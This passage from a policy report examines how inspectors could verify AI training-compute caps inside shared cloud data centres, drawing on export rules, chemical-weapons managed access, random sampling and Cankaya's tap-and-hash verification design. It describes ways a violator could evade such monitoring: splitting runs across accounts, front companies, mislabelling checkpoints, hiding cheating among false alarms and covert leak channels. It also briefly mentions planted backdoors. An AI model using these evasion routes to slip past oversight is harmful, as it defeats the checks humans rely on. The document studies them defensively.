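Customer checks have since returned through export controls. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its conditions for selling certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to use "rigorous" procedures to identify customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. In November, BIS (2026) announced a broader rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November.

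Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that companies based in China or certain other countries will get more than a set amount of computing power there. TechCrunch estimates that this threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The suspect tenant in the hypothetical zone has 800, so it would be just above the threshold if its parent company were Chinese.

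Data centres have a strong reason to cooperate. If a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers customers who train or supply models for companies in restricted countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may therefore need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them this information.

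The November rule is law, unlike the provider reporting that Heim and colleagues proposed, but it serves a different purpose. Its threshold measures the computing power available to a company, not the operations used in a training run. A Chinese company could exceed it without training anything, and a US company could train a model of any size for its own use without being covered. The rule's legal footing is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority, which Congress has not passed. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the public can comment until 18 January 2027. It is too early to know how well the checks work.

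### When the provider may be the suspect

A provider that is itself breaking the agreement has a strong incentive to give a false answer. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to their cloud provider. Heim and colleagues expect unusually strong incentives to collude in these cases. They call for outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection, and accept that a regulator may have to inspect in-house computing directly.

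The audits that providers already commission would not be enough. AWS has outside auditors check its security controls over 12-month periods and publishes the results about six weeks after each period ends. These audits test whether the controls worked, so they wouldn't show whether a particular tenant trained a model last month. An auditor would need to compare the placement record with evidence that the provider did not write, such as chip sales and the utility's electricity readings. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests regular anonymised usage reports to auditors, a registry of advanced chips, and inspections whose findings should match the reports. The comparison has to be detailed, because the suspect run uses only 2% of the hypothetical zone's accelerators and could easily go unnoticed in an electricity bill for the whole zone.

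### When a government controls the answer

An honest provider may still have to obey its government. Heim and colleagues point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to assist intelligence work if directed, and to US orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Auditors who need a licence from the same government would be little help.

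They suggest that, among allies, a provider could report to the government of the country where its customer is based. This might calm fears of foreign spying, but in a treaty between rivals it could let the suspect's own government control the answer.

An independent check would need evidence from outside that government's control. Scher and Thiergart assume that states themselves may try to cheat. They describe international inspectors who would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. They also recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Chip makers' sales records could help inspectors judge whether the count was complete. The inspectors would have to enter the building, but they could count chips without reading any tenant's data.

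### When one actor poses as many customers

A tenant can also deceive a truthful provider. Under MIRI's thresholds, the tenant could split a run of 10²⁴ operations across 100 accounts with one server each. Each account would use about 10²² operations, the point at which approval and monitoring begin, and would look like a small customer.

Heim and colleagues are more optimistic about runs split between providers. If the threshold is just above today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a violator would have to use more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few providers have enough capacity. This argument works less well for a limit as low as MIRI's, because many more companies could supply the smaller shares. It does not apply to a violator who opens many accounts with one provider that fails to notice they belong to the same customer.

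The obvious check is to find out who ultimately owns each customer, as banks do for high-risk clients. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast a customer is computing, as well as how much computing it does in total, since a developer could train a model partly with one provider and continue with another. Providers would have to compare records to notice the switch, which could raise competition-law problems and expose customers' business secrets.

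Ownership checks can fail if a front company has plausible owners and genuine paperwork. Traffic between accounts could still link them, and the provider can look for that traffic without reading the data. Inspectors who distrust the provider, however, would need their own meter on the network.

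## The case for managed access

To check a provider's answers, inspectors have to enter a building that also holds other tenants' machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar conflict through managed access, which lets the inspected side shield unrelated secrets if it addresses the inspectors' concern in another way.

### The bargain in Part X

Under paragraphs 38 to 50 of Part X, the 108-hour deadline for access still applies, but the inspectors and the state negotiate how far the inspectors may go in any particular place, which tests they may run and what information the state will provide.

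The state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional duties it has regarding property rights and searches. It may also take measures to protect national security, but it may not use either ground to hide a violation.

A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the concern in another way. This duty applies separately to each place it shields, so if it covers a machine or closes a room, it must try to show that the machine or room plays no part in the alleged violation. Part X suggests doing this by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

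The inspectors accept limits too. They may use only the methods they need to settle the concern, and they should start with the least intrusive ones wherever possible. They may not look for or record information clearly unrelated to the concern, and they may not keep anything they collect that later proves irrelevant. MIRI's draft treaty has no such rule on what inspectors keep. The rule would help bystander tenants, although they could not check that an inspector had deleted copies of their files.

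It is less clear who makes the final decision on shielding. Part X gives the inspected state a right to take protective measures. But *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, where the prevailing view was that the state can use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors agree. In practice each side has some leverage, because the state controls entry and the inspectors' final report must evaluate how much access they received.

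### The same measures in a data hall

Part X lists seven examples of protective measures. The table groups them and gives a possible data-hall equivalent for each. Only two of the equivalents come from AI proposals. The others are extrapolations from the chemical rules, and no AI proposal appears to include them.

| Measure in Part X | Equivalent in a data hall | Origin of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
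| Remove papers; cover displays and equipment | Cover customer names on cages and equipment labels, and the screens in the control room | Extrapolation |
| Log off computers | Lock the provider's management consoles but leave the tenants' servers running | Extrapolation |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Read chip identifiers and compare them with an inventory | AI proposals |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Run a test that reports only whether a server is training a model | Extrapolation |
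| Let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings or rooms | Let inspectors choose a limited number of chips, servers or racks | AI proposals |
| Admit only individual inspectors | Admit one inspector to a sensitive cage | Extrapolation |

Covers would probably do little to protect tenants' data, because little of it is visible. Harack and colleagues think it exceedingly unlikely that an inspector using only human senses would learn anything highly sensitive in a data centre. The inspector would see the building layout, hardware and connections they came to examine. The layout could still interest a saboteur, and a control-room screen might show customers' names. Nuclear inspectors have long worked with covers and measurements taken from outside an object, but Harack and colleagues note that negotiators would still have to devise equivalents for AI hardware.

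Logging off computers needs more care. In a chemical plant, the computers are usually incidental to the suspected activity, so a state can switch them off without hiding much. In a data hall, the computers are what inspectors have come to examine, so a state that applied the chemical rule literally could shut down every server and leave no running workload to inspect. An AI treaty would have to limit logging off to consoles and forbid anyone to stop or alter the suspect workload.

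Chemical inspectors already use restricted tests. Their main laboratory instrument has "blinding" software with five levels, each of which withholds more of the result. At the strictest level, it reports only whether a banned chemical is present. Tucker notes that the chemist can't tell whether the match was exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working, and that the software doesn't report chemicals missing from the treaty's lists. The workshop's alternative was to show more of the result but run every analysis in front of the inspected state's representatives.

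The simplest restricted test for a data hall is an inventory check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors who record chip identifiers and compare them with what the owner declared. It cites as a precedent the limited, highly structured visits in which nuclear inspectors count the warheads on deployed missiles. An inventory check exposes almost nothing about tenants, but it only shows which chips are in the hall. Inspectors would learn more from a test that detected whether a server was training a model, but they would want to check its accuracy first on jobs they already knew to be training or something else.

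In a chemical weapons inspection, the team can wait at the door of a pilot plant while one member walks through to confirm that it contains no banned weapons or activities. Similarly, a single inspector could enter a cage rented by a hospital or a defence contractor, count the accelerators and check whether any cables ran towards the suspect's cluster. Fewer people would see the cage, but the rest of the team would have to rely on what one colleague saw.

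Part X also bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from the inspection team. This rule would ease the fear of a rival's engineers walking through the data halls, though inspectors from other countries could also be spies. To copy it, an agreement with only the United States and China as members would need inspectors from other countries. The requesting state may also propose an observer, who does not share the inspectors' duty to protect sensitive data. According to Tucker, the inspected state may refuse the observer, and the inspectors then record the refusal in their report.

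### Choosing servers at random

Random selective access is a managed-access technique in which inspectors choose a limited number of places to examine. Because the inspected party can't predict their choice, finding no violations in those places is also some evidence of compliance in the places they didn't examine.

Several AI proposals would have inspectors check a random sample. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that they examine a random sample of an owner's chips for signs of a forbidden training run. Belfield suggests a narrower check, in which inspectors visit only the largest clusters and open randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with their remote-monitoring features. Harack and colleagues propose sampling jobs instead of machines. If a violator splits a large run into a thousand small workloads, a random sample would probably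 include some of them, so inspectors don't need to test every small workload in the data centre.

The size of the sample depends on how much of the zone the hidden run occupies. Suppose that inspectors pick n of the hypothetical zone's 5,000 servers, and that k of the 5,000 are working on the run. The chance that at least one pick hits the run is

1 − C(5,000 − k, n) ÷ C(5,000, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/5,000)ⁿ,

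where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

If the run occupies 2,500 servers, half the zone, each pick has an even chance of missing it. Five picks therefore have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of all missing it and about a 97% chance of finding it. If the run occupies 100 servers, as a run of 10²⁴ operations would over 36 days, five picks find it only about 10% of the time, and inspectors would need 147 picks for a 95% chance. If the run occupies a single server, the same chance would require 4,750 picks, or 95% of the zone.

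With 147 picks, inspectors would examine at least one server belonging to just over 100 of the 199 bystander tenants, if those tenants are all of average size. They could disturb far fewer tenants if they started with good information about where the run is. The next table covers the case where all 100 of the run's servers are inside the area that inspectors sample.

| Area sampled | Servers in the area | Picks needed for a 95% chance | Bystander servers among the picks, on average |
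|---|---|---|---|
| Whole zone | 5,000 | 147 | 144 |
| One building | 1,250 | 36 | 33 |
| One hall | 250 | 6 | about 4 |
| One network cluster | 125 | 2 | fewer than 1 |

If a whistleblower can name the right cluster, inspectors need only two picks. But a clean result there would not show whether the rest of the zone is clean. To clear the whole zone, inspectors would have to sample all of it, including the servers of tenants nobody suspects.

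These figures depend on three assumptions. First, the inspectors must be able to choose freely from a complete list. A provider that could predict their picks, or leave a hall off the list, could keep the run out of the sample. An accurate list of machines matters more than an accurate list of customers, because inspectors who pick physical servers can find the run whatever account name it uses.

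Second, nobody can be allowed to clear the machines before inspectors arrive. Part X requires at least 12 hours' notice of the site's location before the inspectors land, and access may take another 108 hours, so a tenant could have five days to stop the run and erase it. Inspectors could instead sample past use by picking a server and a date from the placement record and asking what the server was doing then, though at present they may not be able to get a trustworthy answer.

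Under Shavit's proposal, the chip's built-in software would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and inspectors would check that the transcript could have produced the saved weights. They could then detect a forbidden run from the past few months even if it had ended. Harack and colleagues point out that this chip feature is speculative and not yet available, and Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security hardware.

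Third, inspectors must recognise the run when they open one of its servers. If they recognised it only half the time, they would need roughly 300 picks instead of 150.

Participants in the workshop that Tucker describes discussed a fictional inspection of a chemical complex that shows how random selection can go wrong. The inspected state let inspectors enter only five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number, and all five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the hosts refused access because it was not among the rooms selected. If only one of the 15 rooms had held evidence, the inspectors would have missed it two times out of three.

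Some participants thought random selection was inappropriate here. It works best on places that look the same from outside and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several argued that the inspectors should have walked through the building with the doors open before choosing their five rooms. Identical server racks suit random selection much better than laboratory rooms do, but inspectors in a data hall could still do roughly the same thing. They could look at the cabling first and reserve some picks for anything odd, as long as they drew the rest at random.

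### An illustrative inspection

This illustrative inspection takes place in the hypothetical zone under an invented treaty that copies Part X's timetable and adds a duty to preserve records. A whistleblower alleges that one tenant has used 800 accelerators for 40 days to train a model above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The two sides have agreed on a perimeter around all four buildings.

Twelve hours before the inspectors land, their agency tells the inspected state which site they will visit. The state immediately orders the provider to freeze the placement record and to stop any deletion of the suspect tenant's files. The provider also sends the agency a short value calculated from the record. If anyone edits the record later, the value will no longer match. Other customers' services continue as normal.

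Part X has no such order, and adding one would be the most important change for a cloud inspection. AI proposals do include the records themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, combines challenge inspections with cloud-provider usage logs tied to customers' verified identities.

At the site, the provider briefs the inspectors and gives them a floor plan and a list of all 5,000 servers. The list names the suspect tenant but gives every other tenant a code number. Part X lets the inspected state point out sensitive areas at this stage, and the provider identifies a cage that holds a hospital's machines. The inspectors count the racks in every hall to check that the list is complete, and one inspector enters the hospital's cage alone.

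The inspectors draw 147 servers at random from the list. At each one, they read the chip identifiers, check the server's position against the floor plan and follow the network cable to its switch. The provider shows them the matching entry in the placement record for each server. On average, about three of the 147 would belong to the suspect tenant.

The sample tests the provider's record. If the suspect were secretly using another 100 servers under other names, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But identifiers and cables might not show that the suspect was using it, so the inspectors would also need a reading of the traffic between servers or a restricted test of the work on each one.

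The work would be slow, and a challenge inspection under the convention lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. A single team working round the clock would have about 34 minutes per server, while four teams working in parallel would have more than two hours. The fictional inspection in Tucker's workshop had 30 inspectors for a complex of about 50 structures, which suggests that the staffing is possible, but cloud inspectors would need different skills. In 2002 the chemical weapons inspectorate did not recruit experts in forensic computing.

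Suppose the sample matches the record, which shows 800 accelerators assigned to the suspect tenant for 40 days. At full speed, they could have carried out about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A single training run would have broken the limit only if the accelerators averaged more than about 37% of full speed. The inspectors therefore ask the tenant for its utilisation logs first, since these reveal much less than the model does.

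The tenant could have falsified its logs, so the inspectors also ask for the code, the training records and two checkpoints. To protect its secrets, the tenant offers to repeat a short stretch of training on its own servers while the inspectors watch. Training from the first checkpoint should produce weights close to the second. This check borrows from Shavit's method but lacks the weights that the chip saves in that method, so a tenant that had prepared a false but consistent history might pass.

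A tenant that refused access would also raise a legal problem. Tucker notes that if a US site has several owners and all deny access, the government needs a separate warrant for each. In a cloud region, the government might need one warrant for the provider's building and records and another for the tenant's data.

At the end of the inspection, the inspectors return the coded list and destroy anything they collected about bystanders. Under the convention's procedure, they would have 72 hours to write a preliminary report, and the inspected state could comment on it. A useful report would state which servers they examined, which they could not, and what the provider offered instead.

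Inspectors could count chips and compare records this year, but they could not rely on catching a state that had prepared to deceive them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI whose top level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. The scheme's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

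### When a cover hides the violation

A violator can use every one of these protections to hide a forbidden run, for example by putting it in a cage marked as a hospital's or by calling the utilisation logs a trade secret. Participants in Tucker's workshop warned against treating managed access as a panacea. They thought it offers inspectors few if any benefits, and that inspectors naturally become suspicious when the other side asks for too much of it.

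The convention addresses this by requiring hosts to offer alternative proof. Under Part X, this duty covers every place to which inspectors have not had full access, including rooms that were not picked in a random draw. The hosts in the fictional laboratory wrongly acted as though the draw had relieved them of this duty. They would have had to make every reasonable effort to show that the high-security area was not being used for anything prohibited, perhaps by letting one inspector look in from the door. A provider that closed the hospital's cage to inspectors would have a similar duty. It could let an inspector count the accelerators inside, or show that no fast network link connected them to the suspect's cluster.

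The duty doesn't guarantee that inspectors will get an answer. A state could make a reasonable effort that proves nothing, and the workshop's participants expected a real violator to refuse entry to the incriminating building, because refusing would do less political damage than being caught. Other governments can still learn something from a refusal if an innocent state could easily have allowed entry. British officials concluded from trial inspections at their own government's sites that an owner can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive.

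That lesson assumes that the host holds the key, but a cloud provider may not. If the tenant encrypts its checkpoints with keys it keeps in another country, or runs its work on servers whose memory the provider can't read, an honest provider can make every reasonable effort and still be unable to show what the servers were doing. If the tenant is abroad, or says it has lost the key, the inspected state may have met its duty in full while the allegation remains unresolved.

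Part X has no rule for this case. Its paragraphs on managed access don't mention encryption, and they require the state, not whoever holds the key, to provide alternative proof. An AI treaty could count a tenant's failure to decrypt as evidence against it, but this would punish tenants who had honestly lost a key or had deleted old checkpoints to save money. States could instead require tenants, as a condition of renting a large cluster, to keep records that inspectors can check later. Tenants would have to start keeping those records before anyone suspected them.

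## The case for sealed evidence instead of direct viewing

Even when tenants keep records, inspectors may not have to read them. A machine could check the records and give inspectors only the answer that both sides have agreed to release. Arms-control researchers call this an information barrier, and they have built several for inspecting nuclear warheads. One, CIVET, analyses a detector's readings on simple hardware that both sides can examine, and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

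Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (MIRI, June 2026) applies the same idea to data centres. It is a draft that invites corrections, and nobody is known to have built the full system.

### How the evidence stays sealed

Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which two rival governments each collude with their own companies. The data centre's operator may try to hide a forbidden workload. The verifier, who checks the operator's claims, may try to steal model weights or customer data. Both want to keep any cheating secret, so the system only has to make detection likely enough that the expected penalty outweighs the gain.

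The system starts recording evidence long before anyone asks a question. Network taps copy the traffic on every link between a group of servers and the outside world. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use similar devices, but these taps would have fixed circuits and no software, leaving attackers little to exploit. Each tap computes a hash of each group of data packets without interpreting them. A hash is a short value that changes completely if the data changes at all.

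Only the hashes go to the verifier. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can recompute each hash and confirm that the tap sends nothing else. The operator keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest that says what each stretch of traffic contained.

A signed hash is a cryptographic commitment, because it fixes a record without revealing it. Suppose a tap records a server sending the single word "hello". The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns this into a 64-character value that begins 2cf24dba, and the verifier stores the value with its time of arrival. Three months later, the verifier challenges the operator to produce the original data. If the operator supplies "hello", the recomputed hash matches. If the operator has changed one letter, to "Hello", the hash begins 185f8db3 and the challenge fails, as it does if the operator has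 deleted the word.

A commitment hides only data that nobody can guess. The verifier in this example could hash every word in a dictionary until one matched. Real packet groups are much longer, but a verifier who already had a copy of a file might still be able to confirm that the file had crossed the link. Cryptographers usually prevent this by mixing a secret random value into the data before hashing it.

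The verifier randomly picks which hashes to challenge. The operator then feeds the matching plaintext into a secure evaluation environment. This environment consists of at least three small computer clusters inside the operator's data centre, with no connection to its networks. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, repeats the claimed computation, and tests the result against the treaty's rules. If all three reach the same verdict, both sides receive it. If they find no problem, they may release nothing more than the list of hashes they checked.

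The clusters need powerful accelerators to repeat the work, and nobody can be sure that such complex chips haven't been compromised. Cankaya would therefore have a much simpler computer control them. This computer would give the accelerators the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so a compromised accelerator could not just return the expected answer.

Random checks take little work because the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the operator holds a million records or a trillion.

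### Why repeated computations have to match

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 gives 10, and adding another 0.4 still gives 10. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 10 + 0.8, which rounds to 11. An accelerator splits each sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how much work the accelerator handles at once.

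Cankaya wants exact matches because a cheating operator could hide messages or extra work in small unexplained differences. The three clusters might also produce different results if each rounded differently.

The evidence is good for inference, the use of a finished model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models repeatedly on Nvidia chips with standard software. The results were bit-for-bit identical when the chip model, software and other settings stayed the same, except in a few routines where parallel units add to the same total in no fixed order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors and tested it against a small model on four types of Nvidia chip. It correctly predicted every bit of the intermediate results that were compared. A verifier therefore may not need the operator's hardware, but does need to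 know the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator split the model across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes during operation, and the operator can log it as a single integer.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs matched, but results changed with the number of inputs and the type of processor. In one compressed number format, the results also depended on the content of the other inputs. Cankaya never saw this in language models, but if a shared AI service used such a format, the verifier might need one customer's request to check another's.

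The inspectors in this case would be enforcing a cap on training, which is harder to repeat than inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* did not test training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) calls training "inherently non-reproducible" and concludes that nobody can detect tampering by comparing the hash of a retrained model. *SciCheck* (2026) concludes more narrowly that two complete runs from different random starting points end with different weights, but that a few steps from a known starting point, with known data, can be repeated apart from small rounding differences.

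In September 2026, the company Gensyn removed even those differences for one small model. The training run described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) did every sum in a fixed order, so anyone can replay any single step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. This shows that exact replay of training is possible, so "inherently" is too strong. But the method took about five times as much accelerator time as optimised training. At that rate, the tenant with 800 accelerators in the hypothetical zone would need 4,000 to finish in the same 36 days. The OPEN-1B run used 48 H100s for about a month and, by a common rule of thumb, took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which MIRI's treaty would even require monitoring.

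The fivefold overhead may be more than a treaty would need. Donaghy and colleagues wanted results that match across different kinds of hardware, but a verifier with the same chips as the operator needs only results that repeat on those chips. Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer repeatable methods because they make training more stable, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek. However, *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimised training.

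Verifiers could instead accept small differences. *OVIG* sets a tolerance from experiments, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does something similar for sampled blocks of training and inference. Donaghy and colleagues object that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a developer can plant with only a few pieces of data. This matters less for a cap on computation, because a few extra pieces of data barely change the total. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes instead to measure how well a permitted computation predicts each output, since a close prediction leaves little room to smuggle out anything else. The prototype has only been sketched so far.

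Commenters on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argued about the same problem. One called exact replay across a whole fleet a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare", because a single unrepeatable component or a software update could break it. After Cankaya pointed to the inference results, the commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training. Cankaya told another reader that it probably makes sense to start with inference and audit finished models until training checks are ready. Under that plan, an agreement that caps training would initially lack the scheme's main check.

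### Attestation and add-on security hardware

Remote attestation could replace some of this repeated work. When a server starts, a security component in its chip hashes the software the server loads and signs the hash with a secret key. An inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If an approved program counted a tenant's training operations, its signed report could become treaty evidence without anyone opening the tenant's files.

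Such a report is only as reliable as the chip and the company that made it. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. To trust a signed report from Nvidia chips in a US data centre, China would have to believe that the US government had not obtained the keys or altered the chips. Chips are also hard to inspect. Cankaya cites researchers who built a malicious circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. *OVIG* calls attestation important but incomplete, because recent attacks on trusted hardware have bypassed its protections.

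A proposed add-on, the guarantee processor, would sit beside an AI chip and encrypt and sign the data coming from it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that it could count operations, record hashes of the training data, and support claims that a chip did not perform certain work. If someone broke into it, it would erase its secrets and blow internal fuses. Its supporters recommend open-source designs so that anyone can check the logic, but an open design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip as drawn, so the chip could still contain hidden circuits.

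Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the verifier's hardware. They let an operator prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. At that speed, 28 such chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day, enough for useful random checks of inference. According to *OVIG*, the technique still requires too much computation for routine training of large models.

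| Method | Whom or what the parties must trust | Use with existing machines |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and secure evaluation | Each side trusts its own computers; both trust simple optical parts that they can inspect, and the guards around the site | Designed for existing machines, but someone must add taps, shielding and guards |
| Remote attestation | The chip maker, its keys and its supply chain | Only on chips that support it, and only if the tenant has turned it on |
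| Guarantee processor | Its designers, its factory and its tamper protection | Someone must first build it and fit it to the machines |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Possible for sampled inference; too costly for routine large-scale training |

A valid proof or signature for one job covers only that job, so inspectors would still need taps or some other complete record to look for jobs the operator left out. Harack and colleagues would combine specialised verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where confidential checks could run.

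### Bystanders in a tapped region

A tap on a shared link records every tenant's traffic. Cankaya proposes that only hashes leave the building. During a challenge, the plaintext stays inside, and not even an encrypted copy goes out. For a hospital among the tenants, this is much better than having an inspector copy a disk, but its patient records could still enter a room where a rival government's computer processes them. Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits from this room could matter, so the design isolates the room and compares every output.

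Someone would also have to store the bystanders' traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, expect the operator to keep everything that the taps hash for as long as the agreement requires. Suppose that the hypothetical zone has ten outside links of 100 gigabits a second, each a tenth full on average. Together they carry

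10 × 10¹¹ × 0.1 ÷ 8 × 86,400 ≈ 1.08 × 10¹⁵ bytes a day,

or about 39 petabytes over 36 days. A cloud provider would have to keep a copy of data that it now only passes along. The archive would attract thieves, and the provider would need a legal basis for it under rules such as the GDPR.

Much of that archive might also be unreadable. Where traffic stays encrypted all the way to the servers, Cankaya and colleagues would have the operator store the temporary keys for each connection. Their design focuses on companies that serve their own AI models to customers, and those companies have the keys. A cloud provider often doesn't, so the hospital and the bank would have to store keys for a treaty that has nothing to do with them.

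Random challenges would fall mostly on these bystanders. A training run exchanges most of its data inside the cluster, and little crosses the outside links except the training data coming in and the finished model going out. Suppose the hidden run's only suspicious traffic is a 10-terabyte checkpoint, about 0.026% of the zone's traffic over the 36 days. If the verifier challenges 3,000 equal slices of the zone's traffic, it has about a 54% chance of hitting the checkpoint, and nearly all the other slices belong to someone else. A 95% chance would take about 11,600 challenges. The verifier could use the operator's manifest to focus on the suspect's traffic, but a dishonest operator could label the checkpoint as a hospital backup.

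Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on outside links catch the export of results but not the hidden run. Export is still worth blocking. Cankaya thinks secret channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power line, can realistically be held below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, the 10-terabyte checkpoint would take about 2,500 years to leak out. To watch the training, the parties would have to tap the much faster network between the accelerators, probably by sampling its fibres at random. Engineers are still testing whether the splitters work at those speeds.

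Links between sites are a harder problem. A reader asked Cankaya whether the scheme would rule out training across several data centres, since data sent from one site could go to unmonitored machines at another. Cankaya called this a "tricky edge case" because the links carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure. He suggested randomly sampling the fibres, and expected future clusters to be large enough for most training to stay on one site. The same reader proposed checking that the hashes leaving one monitored site match those arriving at the next. In a commercial cloud region, traffic between buildings is routine, so a provider would need taps and guards at every connected site before the hashes could account for that traffic. The hashes would still cover only the sites the verifier knows about, and Cankaya agrees that finding secret data centres is a separate, more political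 problem.

Cankaya's target cost is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times what the AI services alone would generate. A zone that also hosts video services and backups might exceed that.

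### At a site with nothing installed

Cankaya wants a system that operators can install in weeks or months, which is too slow for an 84-hour challenge inspection. Even taps fitted on the first day would hold no hashes from before the team arrived, though they could record whether a large file left during the inspection.

The provider could also commit to its existing placement record, as in the illustrative inspection, but inspectors could not tell from the hash whether the provider had falsified the record the week before.

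Even on servers with attestation turned on, a new signature would describe the software running now, not last month's job. Cankaya also discusses filling a machine's memory with random data to prove that nothing else is there. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives, but it would destroy the evidence inspectors came to find.

The secure evaluation environment is probably the most useful part for a surprise visit. Cankaya thinks it could be as small as three racks, so governments could in principle build and test the racks in advance and bring them to the site. The suspect tenant could then repeat a short stretch of training inside the environment, and inspectors would learn only whether the result matched. No proposal appears to include a portable version, and Cankaya leaves secure installation out of the working paper. This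 approach would protect the tenant's secrets better than direct viewing, but the tenant could still pass by preparing a false training history. To rule that out, the verifier would need commitments made at the time of the original run.

### Telling a fault from cheating

A failed check doesn't reveal the cause of the failure. If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, Cankaya counts that as a failed challenge. If a repeated computation gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the work, but someone may have logged the wrong software version, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. If the three clusters disagree, they release no verdict, and the disagreement triggers an investigation. A malicious cluster could cause disagreements on purpose to send the verifier one bit of secret information each time, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

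If the verifier runs 3,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 gives a false alarm, there will be about 110 false alarms a year. An operator who cheated rarely enough to cause one real alarm a month could hide that alarm among the nine false ones. A commenter on the working paper's online version made this objection, and argued that false alarms could teach the verifier to ignore real ones. The risk is greatest where software has to judge what a computation was for, as Cankaya's proposed AI "inspector agents" would, and smaller where it only compares hashes.

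Cankaya recognises that if operators can blame every alarm on a malfunction, the system deters nobody, and that if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement collapses. The working paper calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure that reveals progressively more information until the parties can tell error from malice, but it does not specify that procedure. Inspectors could begin by repeating the check and testing neighbouring records, since a random bit flip should spoil one result, while a false claim about the software would probably spoil many. If that didn't settle the matter, the next step would be to reveal some of the data, which in a shared region might belong to an uninvolved customer.

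## The case for keeping large AI runs out of shared halls

If uninvolved customers' work ran in a different building, a failed check could not expose their data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest data centres built only for AI, where governments could apply security, verification and enforcement measures without affecting other computing. They rate this as highly feasible and roughly estimate that it would take one to two years. No AI agreement in force is known to require this separation.

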